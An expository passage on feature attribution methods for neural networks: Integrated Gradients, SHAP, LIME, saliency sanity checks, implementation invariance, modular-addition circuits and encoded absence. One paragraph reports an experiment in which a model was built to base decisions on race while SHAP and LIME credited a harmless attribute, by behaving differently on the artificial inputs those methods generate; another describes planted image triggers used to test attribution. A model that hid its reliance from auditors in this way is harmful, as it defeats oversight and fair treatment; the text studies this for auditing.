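If the user knows the model is linear, the ambiguity disappears, because dividing an IG score by the input's distance from its baseline gives the slope everywhere. Weaker knowledge can be enough. Suppose the slope of a one-input model changes by at most β when x changes by 1. A score of 1 in the example means that the average slope between 0 and 1 is 1, so the slope at x = 1 is at least 1 − β/2. If β is less than 2, that slope is positive, and a small increase in x must raise the output. No such limit holds for g, whose slope jumps from 2 to −2 at a single point.

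Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) generalise this idea in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They imagine a user who knows that the model belongs to some class F and has seen its prediction at one input. The user can rule out every model in F that makes a different prediction there. They call an explanation informative if also ruling out the models with a different explanation leaves a less complex set than the prediction alone does.

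They measure complexity by how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Draw n data points x₁, …, xₙ, toss a fair coin to give each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and find the function in the set that agrees best with the labels. The average result is the Rademacher complexity:

Rₙ(F) = E [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

(Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, because the best value may only be approached.) The same kind of score can be informative for one class and uninformative for another:

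| Score | Informative for | Not informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | linear functions with bounded coefficients; functions whose gradients are bounded and change at a limited rate | linear functions with tiny wiggles added; all bounded differentiable functions |
| SHAP (marginal) | decision trees up to a fixed depth, given enough data points | decision trees of any depth; sums of one-input trees of any depth |

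A gradient may mean little, because tiny wiggles in a model's output can change the gradient a lot. Adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to a model changes its output by at most 0.001, but can change its slope by as much as 10. Limiting the size of the gradient doesn't fix this by itself, because the gradient could still change abruptly close to the input.

SHAP uses much more of the model than a gradient does, so the negative result for trees is more surprising. A marginal SHAP score depends on the model's overall average and on its outputs for points that share at least one feature value with the input. A deep tree can give each of the other data points its own region, small enough to contain no point that shares a feature value with the input. The tree can then output almost anything at those data points and keep the same scores.

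Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are "meaningless" for auditing unless a developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. They find it hard to imagine such explanations being appropriate under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which they cite as an example of a legal right to an explanation. However, when a model is a sum of trees that each use one input, SHAP recovers exactly how much each input's contribution to a prediction differs from that input's average contribution. Their definition counts this as uninformative because it doesn't limit what the model does on other inputs, but an applicant who only wants to know about one decision has still learned something. Their conclusion is much harder to avoid for an auditor who wants to know how the model treats other people.

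Günther and colleagues also show that a developer can make a gradient informative by guaranteeing that, within a distance r of the input, it changes by no more than δ per unit of distance. For example, if a one-input model has a slope of 1 at the input, with δ = 2 and r = 0.5, its output can't start to fall within that distance. They expect many of their negative results to carry over to gradients smoothed over small neighbourhoods, but they are less sure about IG because its path covers a larger region.

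### Running the model again

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the task concretely and then evaluating the model repeatedly on inputs relevant to it. They found that this simple approach can outperform many attribution methods that are more complicated. One more evaluation, at x = 1.01, distinguishes the two models above, since f outputs 1.01 and g outputs 0.98.

The number of evaluations a question needs is easy to estimate. Suppose someone wants to know whether small changes to an application can reverse a rejection, and 5% of the allowed changes would do so. The probability that sixty random changes would all fail is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. Testing sixty changes takes no more work than many IG calculations. If only one allowed change in a thousand would reverse the rejection, reaching the same confidence would take about 3,000 evaluations.

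The user also has to know which inputs to test. Repeated evaluations can settle whether savings affect a credit rating, but a user won't check the date on the form without first suspecting that the model might use it. An attribution score can help users form such suspicions, provided someone then tests them.

### Maps from networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had already raised a more basic doubt about whether some popular heatmaps depend on the trained model at all, and they designed two tests to check.

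In one test, researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in stages, from the output towards the input, and redrew the attribution heatmap at each stage. They used 17 stages for Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. If the heatmap reflects what the network learned, randomizing the weights should change it.

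In the other test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, because the shuffled labels had no real relation to the images it was trained on. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU on the way back to the input, failed because its maps hardly changed however much of the network was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM's maps by those from guided backpropagation, also failed.

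Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline remained visible after the weights in several blocks of the network were randomised. The ranking of the pixels also stayed similar if the signs of the scores were ignored. With the signs included, the rank correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

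Multiplying gradients by the input can make unrelated attribution maps look alike. If 80% of the pixels in a picture of a digit are black and the rest are equally bright, multiplying the picture by two unrelated sets of random gradients gives every black pixel a score of 0 in both maps, so the digit from the picture is visible in both. The absolute scores have a rank correlation of about 0.98, although the signed scores have a correlation of about 0.

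Adebayo and colleagues compared some of these maps to the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that involves no trained model, and found that the two can look very similar. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in a heatmap may well conclude that the network recognised the bird, even though a network with random weights would have produced much the same outline.

### Were the tests fair?

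Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images could cause these failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map for the trained network highlights it, and a map for a random network may highlight it too. ImageNet photographs have a milder version of the problem because they often show one centred object.

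The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenters use to compare the maps. Yona and Greenfeld therefore varied the task. They pasted two photographs side by side, one from a group that included espresso and one from a group that included baboons, and trained a network to name only the object from the espresso group. It reached about 77% accuracy. In their example maps, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the espresso for this network, but highlighted both halves of the image for networks without that training. The two methods also gave correct maps for images that combined digits with rectangles and circles, where the network had to identify either the digit or the shape.

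This rules out the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what a network has learned. But it doesn't make the earlier maps more useful, because on ordinary photographs they still barely distinguished a trained network from a random one. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence also consists mainly of example maps that readers have to judge by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues warned against.

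The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should debug a model with a method whose output doesn't depend on the model, but they object that this requirement may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Adebayo and colleagues likewise offered their tests as checks to run before using a method, not as a judgment on existing methods.

Günther and colleagues (2025) show how weak the requirement is by considering an "explanation" that simply repeats the model's prediction. It depends on the model and the input, and randomising the weights would generally change it, but it tells the user nothing new. A method that fails a well-designed randomisation test is therefore unsuitable for debugging, but passing meets only a minimal requirement. The useful comparison now is between methods on a particular task with a known answer.

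### Scores that a model's builder can control

LIME and marginal SHAP often run the model on inputs that never occur in real data, so their scores depend partly on behaviour that users will never encounter.

The copied-feature example from the previous section shows how large this effect can be. The model outputs 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1), the only inputs in the data, but its outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) can be any numbers a and b. At (1, 1), the marginal SHAP scores are then:

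- score of x1 = (1 + a − b)/4
- score of x2 = (1 − a + b)/4

The model makes the same predictions on real data whether a = 1 and b = 0, which gives all the credit to x1, or a = 0 and b = 1, which gives it all to x2. Günther and colleagues prove a general version of this for data that lie on a diagonal, where SHAP is uninformative for the same reason.

A dishonest developer can design a model so that attribution scores hide what it relies on. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) summarises a 2020 experiment by Slack and colleagues in which a model based its decisions on a sensitive attribute such as race, while SHAP attributed them to a harmless one such as age. This kind of deception is possible because the model can behave one way on inputs that look real and another way on the artificial inputs that the explanation method generates. LIME is vulnerable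 to the same trick.

Such a model has to be built deliberately, so the experiment doesn't estimate how often scores mislead by accident. The result matters most when the developer has a reason to hide something and also supplies the explanation. Ordinary models raise a different concern. Training rewards correct outputs on realistic inputs and puts little direct pressure on outputs for other inputs, so a model's behaviour on half-deleted text or greyed-out images may not resemble its behaviour on real cases. An auditor can reduce the risk of being misled by comparing outcomes for real people who differ in the sensitive attribute but are otherwise similar. Conditional Shapley values can't replace this comparison, because they can give a nonzero score to an attribute that the model ignores.

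### Planting a cue and looking for it

With ordinary data, nobody knows which features a network uses, so a heatmap that looks wrong may accurately show that the network relies on unexpected features. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a cue that the network has to use. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) changed images or texts, along with their labels, so that a network could do well only by relying on the change. They tested saliency maps, attention weights and extracted text passages against these known cues and found several deficiencies.

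Finding a cue is harder when the user does not know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on planted artefacts. They found that the explanations were ineffective when the user did not know the artefact in advance, especially if it was hard to see in a heatmap, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes pointed to an artefact that the network did not rely on, which is a serious problem for anyone using heatmaps to judge whether a model is sound.

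Casper and colleagues (2023) added triggers to images to make a network give a chosen wrong answer, then compared maps from 16 attribution methods with the trigger's true location. Most methods usually did better than an edge detector. All but one almost always did worse than a blank map. The exception was the method Zeiler and Fergus used on the Pomeranian, which involves covering parts of the image and observing how the output changes.

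The error measure favours the blank map. It is the average difference per pixel between a map and the trigger's true location. If a trigger covers 2% of the image, a blank map has an error of 0.02. A map that marks the trigger perfectly but gives every other pixel a faint score of 0.05 has an error of 0.049, even though a person would spot the trigger in it at once. The edge detector is a fairer comparison, and most methods did better than it.

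Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to predict a model's outputs with and without explanations. Few of the five explanation methods they tested on text and tabular data clearly helped, but LIME improved predictions on tabular data. This is direct evidence that attribution scores can teach people something about a model's behaviour, at least when the inputs are a modest number of named features.

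Scores have also helped people find failures. Ziegler and colleagues (2022) gave people a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced a text classifier, to help them edit a passage until the classifier made a mistake. The search took a lot of human effort and stayed close to the original passage. The task suited attribution well because the classifier ran again after each edit, so a misleading highlight wasted some time but did not lead to a false conclusion.

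Michiels and colleagues report that their causal version of IG scaled to thousands of genes and, on real single-cell data, recovered the transcription factors behind a cell's response better than the other methods they compared. They were testing their own method and supplied it with known causal structure, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary heatmaps. But a ranked list of genes is useful even if it contains mistakes, because biologists can use it to decide which genes to test first.

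## The same function computed by different mechanisms

Running a model again on well-chosen inputs can settle questions about its behaviour, but it can't settle how the model works. Someone who knew the output for every possible input would still not know the steps in between, because different steps can lead to the same outputs. Many attribution scores have the same limit:

1. Some methods depend only on the function a network computes, meaning its output for each possible input. Two networks that compute the same function therefore get the same scores.
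2. Two networks can compute the same function through different intermediate quantities.
3. So these methods cannot tell such networks apart, and nobody can read the mechanism off the scores.

Sundararajan and colleagues named the property in the first premise implementation invariance and made it one of their axioms.

### Which methods depend only on the function

Software computes a gradient by working back through the layers, so the result might seem to depend on what those layers do. If an input x affects a hidden quantity h, which affects the output f, the chain rule gives ∂f/∂x = ∂f/∂h × ∂h/∂x. That product is the slope of the whole function, and a network with a different hidden quantity would arrive at the same slope. IG averages gradients, so it has the same property. SHAP and LIME run the network and record its outputs without looking inside. (LIME also needs to use the same random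 copies for both networks.)

Neither DeepLIFT nor layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) has this property. LRP starts from the output and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn.

Sundararajan and colleagues considered it a fault for attribution scores to differ between networks that compute the same function. Their definition of attribution does not mention how the network gets from the inputs to the output. They also point out that a network may have more weights than it needs, so different random starting values can lead training to different weights for the same function. A doctor would not want the heatmap of a scan to change for that reason. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add that without the axiom ruling out such differences, scores might carry information about the network's architecture. A researcher looking for the mechanism wants that information.

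### Two networks for one alarm

The smoke alarm from earlier, min(1, x1 + x2), can run on either of these networks:

- add-and-cap network: ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- no-smoke network: 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

The add-and-cap network adds the two readings and subtracts whatever exceeds 1. The no-smoke network has a single neuron that is most active when there is no smoke, and it subtracts that neuron's activation from 1.

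| Detectors that find smoke | Adding neuron | Capping neuron | No-smoke neuron | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| one | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At (1, 1), the hidden activations are 2 and 1 in the add-and-cap network and 0 in the no-smoke network. Each input still gets the same scores in both networks, 0 from the gradient and 0.5 from IG and SHAP.

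The difference would matter to anyone maintaining the alarm. A fault that held the adding neuron at zero would keep the alarm from ever sounding, while a fault that held the no-smoke neuron at zero would make it sound constantly.

The two networks agree only for non-negative readings. At (−1, 0), the add-and-cap network outputs 0 and the no-smoke network outputs −1. This doesn't affect IG or SHAP with a baseline of zeros, because neither method evaluates the networks at negative readings. But SmoothGrad averages gradients over copies of the input with random noise added, and near (0, 0) some of those copies would contain negative readings. Its scores for the two networks could then differ, even though the networks give the same output for every real reading.

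More detailed scores have the same problem if they also come from the function alone. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) describes a network whose output is large when exactly one of two inputs is on. With a baseline of zeros, IG gives the same scores to (0, 0), where neither input has an effect, and (1, 1), where their effects cancel. The paper's method, Integrated Hessians, applies IG to the IG scores to measure how one input changes the score of another.

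Take x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2, a smooth function with this behaviour. At (1, 1), Integrated Hessians gives each input an effect of 0.5 by itself and an interaction of −0.5 with the other input, which add up to 0. At (0, 0), all four numbers are 0. This is real information about how the inputs combine in the function. But second derivatives belong to the function just as first derivatives do, so the method would describe both alarm networks in nearly the same way. (Small differences would remain, because Janizek and colleagues first replace each ReLU with a smooth curve.)

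Systems with much less in common can also match exactly. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares two noisy systems of on/off units. In one, each of four units computes whether an odd number of the other three are on, so signals travel in loops. The other is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it. After two steps, the output equals the input with a probability of 0.578 in both systems, whatever state the other units start in. In the looped system, the other units' starting states enter the calculation twice and cancel. The measure φ, meant to capture how far a system works as a whole rather than as separate parts, is 0.28 bits for the looped system and 0 for the chain.

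### A table or a rule

Modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, is a larger example. With a modulus of p, the inputs are two numbers from 0 to p − 1, and the answer is the remainder after dividing their sum by p. With p = 12, 9 + 5 gives 2. A network could store a separate answer for every pair of numbers, or it could apply one rule to all pairs.

In *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, Lžičař (2026) counts the independent ways the predictions can change under each mechanism, a number called the rank. The network outputs p logits for each of the p² input pairs (a, b). Adding the same number to all p logits doesn't change the probabilities, so each pair's predictions can change in p − 1 independent ways. A lookup table allows these changes separately for every pair, so its rank is p²(p − 1). A shared rule uses one set of logits and shifts it according to a + b. Any change to that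 set affects every pair, so the rank is only p − 1. For p = 11, the ranks are 1,210 and 10, although the two mechanisms make the same predictions with the same confidence.

Researchers cannot tell from the rank which mechanism a trained network uses. Lžičař trained an ordinary network on the task with p = 11 and measured a rank of 1,210 when all the weights could vary freely, and a rank of 10 when counting only changes shared by all pairs. For p = 5 and p = 7, untrained networks with random weights already had the expected ranks. Researchers have to specify the mechanism first, using evidence from the architecture or from interventions, because the predictions don't determine it.

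Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found a shared rule in a trained network by examining its weights and activations. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 30% of all pairs with p = 113. It learned to treat addition as rotation around a circle:

1. The first layer turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency.
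2. The middle layers add the two angles by multiplying: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), with a similar formula for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, the last layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.
4. The network adds up these cosines for five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). They all peak at the correct answer and tend to cancel elsewhere.

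Several tests support this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits. Using that sum instead of the real logits lowers the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The network's performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies.

Input scores would show none of this, because the angles and frequencies are quantities inside the network and the scores cover only its two inputs. Suppose someone uses SHAP to explain the probability of the correct answer, with all pairs equally likely. If only one of the two numbers is known, every answer is equally likely, so the correct one has an average probability of 1/113. If both are known, its probability is close to 1. Each number therefore gets a score of about (1 − 1/113)/2 = 0.496, for every pair. The scores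 would be the same for a lookup table or any other network that solves the task.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied began by memorising its training pairs. It soon got all of them right but did badly on other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, so testing it on new pairs before then was enough to expose the memorisation. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) hypothesises that memorising and generalising circuits are the only two families of circuits that matter for the loss on this task. But networks that have stopped memorising may still differ in how they generalise.

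### Same answers, different functions

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two general methods for modular addition. The Clock method is the one Nanda and colleagues found. The Pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two being added. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line gives the answer. This works badly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 3 and 9 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 4 and 10, although the sums differ. The network compensates by using several circles. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

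For a single circle, the logits for an answer c are:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula, the distance of the midpoint from the centre, lowers the network's confidence when a and b are far apart but rarely changes which answer has the highest logit. Zhong and colleagues trained one network with a standard attention mechanism, which can multiply its inputs, and one with constant attention. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

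The two networks also differed in their gradients. For each network, Zhong and colleagues computed the gradients of a logit with respect to the vectors that represent a and b, and measured how similar the two gradients were in direction. The average similarity was 99.37% for the constant-attention network and 33.36% for the standard one. The Clock method multiplies its inputs and generally produces unequal gradients, so a value near 100% rules it out for the constant-attention network.

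This is consistent with the argument about implementation invariance, because networks with different logits compute different functions. But two trained networks will seldom agree on every logit, which limits how often the argument applies in practice, and gradients may hold some evidence about the mechanism. To use that evidence, Zhong and colleagues needed to know in advance what gradients each method would produce, because someone who had never heard of the Clock method would have learned little from a similarity of 99.37%.

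Researchers also disagree about whether Clock and Pizza are different mechanisms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied the neurons belonging to each learned representation as a group, across hundreds of circuits. They conclude that both kinds of network implement the same algorithm, with representations of equivalent shape. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues for a single abstract algorithm. Two networks can match in outline but differ in detail, so a claim that they share a mechanism should state the level of detail at which it holds. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm for estimating whether two models share an interpretation without first interpreting either one.

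### Networks built by hand

Planted cues tell researchers which inputs a network must use, but not how it uses them. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, made sure of both by setting every weight by hand. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a memory that it updates at each step. Hao built four of them for three tasks:

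- Counting: decide whether a string has more a's than b's. The network keeps a counter that goes up for each a and down for each b.
- Finding pairs: decide whether a string contains a followed by b, b by c, c by d or d by c, possibly with other letters in between. Hao built two networks for this task. One uses seven counters. The other imitates a finite-state automaton, so its memory holds only its current state and the last letter.
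- Predicting brackets: name the bracket that must close next. The network stores the unclosed brackets in a stack, with the latest on top.

All four networks solve their tasks perfectly. Hao tested five methods on them: occlusion (replacing a symbol with zeros), gradient saliency, gradient times input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. Only gradient times input and integrated gradients fully matched the expected heatmaps, and only on the counting task. On the bracket network, the three gradient-based methods gave every symbol a score of zero because the relevant neurons were saturated.

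The two networks for finding pairs classify every string identically. To test an attribution method, Hao repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring letter of a string until no pair was left. A good method should need few deletions.

| Method | Letters deleted, counter network | Letters deleted, automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Gradient saliency | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
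| IG | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

IG came close to the best possible result on the counter network but was hardly better than random deletion on the automaton network. Hao observes that nobody knows which kind of computation a trained network performs, so there is no way to check whether an attribution method suits it.

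The heatmaps differ because occlusion and IG also use inputs that are not letters, and the networks agree only on strings of letters. Gradient-based methods are supposed to satisfy implementation invariance, but that property covers only networks that agree on every input. In the string aacb, the a's and the b matter and the c doesn't. If occlusion replaces the c with zeros, the counter network doesn't count it, and its answer stays the same. The automaton network returns to its starting state, loses its record of both a's, and reads only the b. Its answer changes, so occlusion gives the c credit.

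A similar difference appears along IG's path from zeros to the letters. When the counter network reads a letter, a counter changes by tanh(u), where u is a setting of the network. For u = 8 and u = 64, this change is almost exactly 1, so the networks are nearly identical on real strings. A tenth of the way along the path, the change is tanh(0.8) = 0.66 for u = 8 and tanh(6.4) = 1.00 for u = 64. Hao found visibly different IG heatmaps for these networks. This does not violate the axiom, which applies only to functions that are exactly equal.

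Hao deliberately pushed many neurons far into saturation, so these networks are more extreme than most trained ones and can't show how common these failures are.

### Compiled transformers

Newer tests use transformers instead of LSTMs. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights, so researchers know the mechanism from the start. The paper warns that results on compiled models may not carry over to trained ones. Compiled models are always simpler, and Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the network's internal state, which makes the variables unusually easy to find.

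Lžičař used Tracr to compile two programs for one rule, "the previous token is a and the current token is b". One program applies the rule directly, and the other breaks it into parts. The two programs agree at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of up to four tokens. At four intermediate steps, Lžičař disabled the two internal directions that the compiler used and checked which pair of directions could account for the change in the logits. The compiler's pair left almost no error. The other named pairs left an error of at least 0.67 relative to the size of the change, and the best of 500 random pairs left between 0.009 and 0.058.

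This success is partly built in, because the test uses the compiler's pair to account for the effect of disabling that same pair. The controls are more informative. At the final output step, all 500 random pairs did as well as the compiler's pair. When Lžičař let each pair mix its two directions freely, the test stopped working at three of the four intermediate steps. The result depended on which interventions the test allowed, even though the mechanism was known and the network was directly accessible.

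### Scores that depend on the implementation

The argument doesn't apply to DeepLIFT, LRP and guided backpropagation, because their scores can change with the implementation, but those scores may still not reveal the mechanism. At (1, 1), DeepLIFT gives each detector 0.5 in both alarm networks, as completeness and symmetry require. Guided backpropagation gives each detector 1 in the add-and-cap network and 0 in the no-smoke network. But a score of 0 would also fit a network that ignores its detectors, so the difference is of little use to someone who doesn't already know the wiring.

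Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which DeepLIFT does distinguish between two networks for the same function:

- late subtraction: ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- early subtraction: ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

At (3, 1), both networks output 1. With a baseline of zeros, IG gives 1.5 to x1 and −0.5 to x2 in both. DeepLIFT gives the same scores for the late-subtraction network, but 2 and −1 for the early-subtraction network. With late subtraction, the total entering the last neuron rises by 2, from −1 to 1, while its output rises by only 1, so DeepLIFT halves every contribution that passes through it. With early subtraction, the total and the output both rise by 1, so the contributions pass through unchanged. DeepLIFT's scores therefore depend on where the network subtracts the 1, but nobody could work out where from the scores alone.

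LRP reflected the mechanism more closely in Hao's bracket network. It highlighted the bracket that had to be closed next and gave the other unclosed brackets smaller scores the deeper they lay in the stack. This matches the weights, which use powers of two to make the top of the stack dominate. For the prediction that nothing needs closing, LRP gave the opening brackets negative scores, which reflects a hidden unit that records whether the stack is empty. Hao could interpret these patterns because he had built the network. On the automaton network, LRP highlighted only the last letter, which hides most of what the network does.

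Scoring internal parts is better supported than scoring inputs. Implementation invariance is not an obstacle, because the neurons and connections are the implementation. When both detectors go from no smoke to smoke, IG applied to the hidden neurons of the alarm networks gives the adding neuron 2, the capping neuron −1 and the no-smoke neuron 1.

*InterpBench* (2024) tests methods for finding circuits on 86 transformers whose circuits are known. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and measures the effect, performed at a level statistically indistinguishable from that of a method that estimates the effects with integrated gradients. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, also provides evidence that attribution methods are useful. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used that benchmark to test RelP, which changes the rules for passing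 gradients back through the network and so depends on the implementation by design. The paper reports that RelP works well for scoring connections between large components as well as finer features, though it is testing its own method.

A method scores well on these benchmarks by finding the right parts. In the alarm, scores of 2 and −1 correctly show that one neuron raises the output and another lowers it, but a researcher would still have to examine the incoming weights to learn that the first adds the readings and the second removes the excess. Barez and colleagues recommend attribution for triage, debugging and initial audits, but consider it insufficient on its own for explaining the internal computation.

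## Features whose absence matters

The no-smoke neuron in the alarm outputs 1 when neither detector finds smoke and 0 when either does, so it responds to the absence of smoke. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in trained image classifiers and named it encoded absence. In their opening illustration, a photograph gives a classifier more evidence for "Irish setter" because it contains no snout typical of another breed. A heatmap of that photograph can highlight the setter's own snout and feet, but it has no place to mark the other breed's missing snout.

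### What counts as an encoded absence

A neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input, and changing nothing else, lowers the neuron's activation:

activation with the concept < activation without the concept

Whether a neuron encodes the absence of a feature depends on the rest of the input. In the dog network from the first section, the ball neuron computes ReLU(ball − snout). If a ball is visible, adding a snout lowers the activation, so the neuron encodes the absence of a snout. If there is no ball, the neuron outputs 0 with or without the snout, so the inequality fails.

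A photograph of a setter may contain neither a spaniel's snout nor a teapot, and the photograph alone doesn't show which absence matters to the network's prediction. Adding an irrelevant concept would not change the prediction.

An encoded absence also differs from a negative score on a feature that is present. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives a medical example. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the lack of sputum and chills points to flu. If the patient did have chills, an inhibitory link from chills to flu would make them count against flu, and an attribution method could give them a negative score. The same link makes the absence of chills count in favour of flu, but then there is no symptom to score.

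Dhurandhar and colleagues' method looks for the smallest addition that would change a prediction. For one handwritten 3, it finds a short horizontal line at the top that would turn the 3 into a 5, and the explanation includes the absence of that line. This works well for digits because a black background means nothing is there. Hesse and colleagues object that black pixels in a photograph can be meaningful.

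Their definition of a concept includes any family of input patterns that affect a neuron in the same way, whether or not a person would recognise it. By this definition, almost any neuron that some pattern can inhibit encodes an absence. Knowing that a neuron encodes an absence is therefore less informative than knowing what is absent and whether that affects the prediction.

### How a network builds one

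A network needs two ingredients: a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept, and a source of positive input for the concept to suppress. An invented example has both:

- spaniel neuron = ReLU(2 × spaniel snout − 1)
- setter neuron = ReLU(2 × red coat − 2 × spaniel neuron)

A photograph of a setter has red coat = 1 and spaniel snout = 0, so the spaniel neuron outputs 0 and the setter neuron outputs 2. Adding a spaniel snout raises the spaniel neuron's output to 1 and lowers the setter neuron's output to 0. Without the red coat, the setter neuron would output 0 whether or not the snout was present.

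The positive input can also come from an average over the previous layer or from a constant, like the 1 in the no-smoke neuron. Hesse and colleagues describe another way to encode a concept's absence, in networks that normalise their activations by rescaling them relative to one another. The concept's detector can have positive weights to every neuron in the next layer except one. When the detector responds, the other neurons' activations rise and the rescaling lowers the activation of the one left out, which therefore encodes the concept's absence.

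### Why the usual pictures leave it out

On the setter photograph, the total input to the spaniel neuron is −1, so slightly increasing the snout's value changes nothing and its gradient is 0. The snout's gradient times input is also 0, and so is its IG score with a baseline of zeros, because the snout's value equals its baseline. The red coat gets all 2 points. A list of active neurons would omit the spaniel neuron. Similarly, a diagram of a language model's computation that included only active features would omit any feature whose absence matters.

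Attribution starts from an input, while feature visualisation starts from a neuron and searches for or generates inputs that activate it as strongly as possible. Both can miss features whose absence matters. The best input for the setter neuron has a red coat and no spaniel snout, but someone who looks at it will see the red coat and not learn that the absence of the snout also matters.

Some baselines do give credit to an absent feature. Suppose every photograph in a dataset shows a red coat and half also show a spaniel snout. The setter neuron's average output is then 1. For a photograph without a snout, the neuron outputs 2, and SHAP credits the missing snout with the difference. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that Expected Gradients can also give credit to a black pixel.

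Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, argue that in medical data the disease itself can be a missing pattern. In pressure recordings from the oesophagus, for example, the normal wave of pressure may be absent. The values there are low, so a baseline of zeros suppresses the IG score where a doctor needs to look. They instead generate a healthy version of the same recording and use that as the baseline. They report more faithful and medically relevant scores than with standard baselines on three medical datasets, though they were testing their own method.

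A better baseline helps less with a spaniel's snout that is absent from a photograph of a setter than with a pressure wave that is missing from a recording. The wave has a known place in the recording, but the photograph has no particular place where the snout should have been.

### Scoring other inputs and minimising a neuron

Hesse and colleagues propose two changes to how people use the existing tools. One, which they call non-target attribution, is to compute a class's attribution scores on inputs from other classes. Some of those inputs will contain the concept whose absence matters. On a photograph with both a red coat and a spaniel snout, IG for the setter neuron gives 2 to the coat and −2 to the snout, which shows that the snout inhibits the neuron.

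The other change is to search for inputs that minimise a neuron's total. The search has to use the total before ReLU, because ReLU turns every negative total into 0. The setter neuron's lowest total is −2, which comes from a spaniel snout with no red coat.

Neither calculation is new, as Hesse and colleagues acknowledge. Attacks on classifiers already use the gradient of a class other than the image's own, and earlier work on feature visualisation tried minimising neurons' activations. Their contribution is to interpret the results as concepts whose absence the neuron encodes.

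### A motion detector and a green pixel

They first tried both changes on a network whose mechanism they knew because they had set its weights by hand. It imitates the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector, a model of how fruit flies see motion. Some of a fly's neurons respond to motion in one direction and respond less when there is also motion in the opposite direction, which helps the fly tell sideways motion from an approaching predator. The network takes two consecutive video frames as input. One output subtracts right-to-left motion from left-to-right motion, and the other averages the two.

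On a sequence with only left-to-right motion, IG for the subtracting output highlighted that motion, and the patches that activated the output most also showed it. Neither result showed that right-to-left motion would suppress the output. When Hesse and colleagues scored the same output on a sequence with motion in both directions, the right-to-left motion got negative scores. The patch that activated the output least also showed right-to-left motion.

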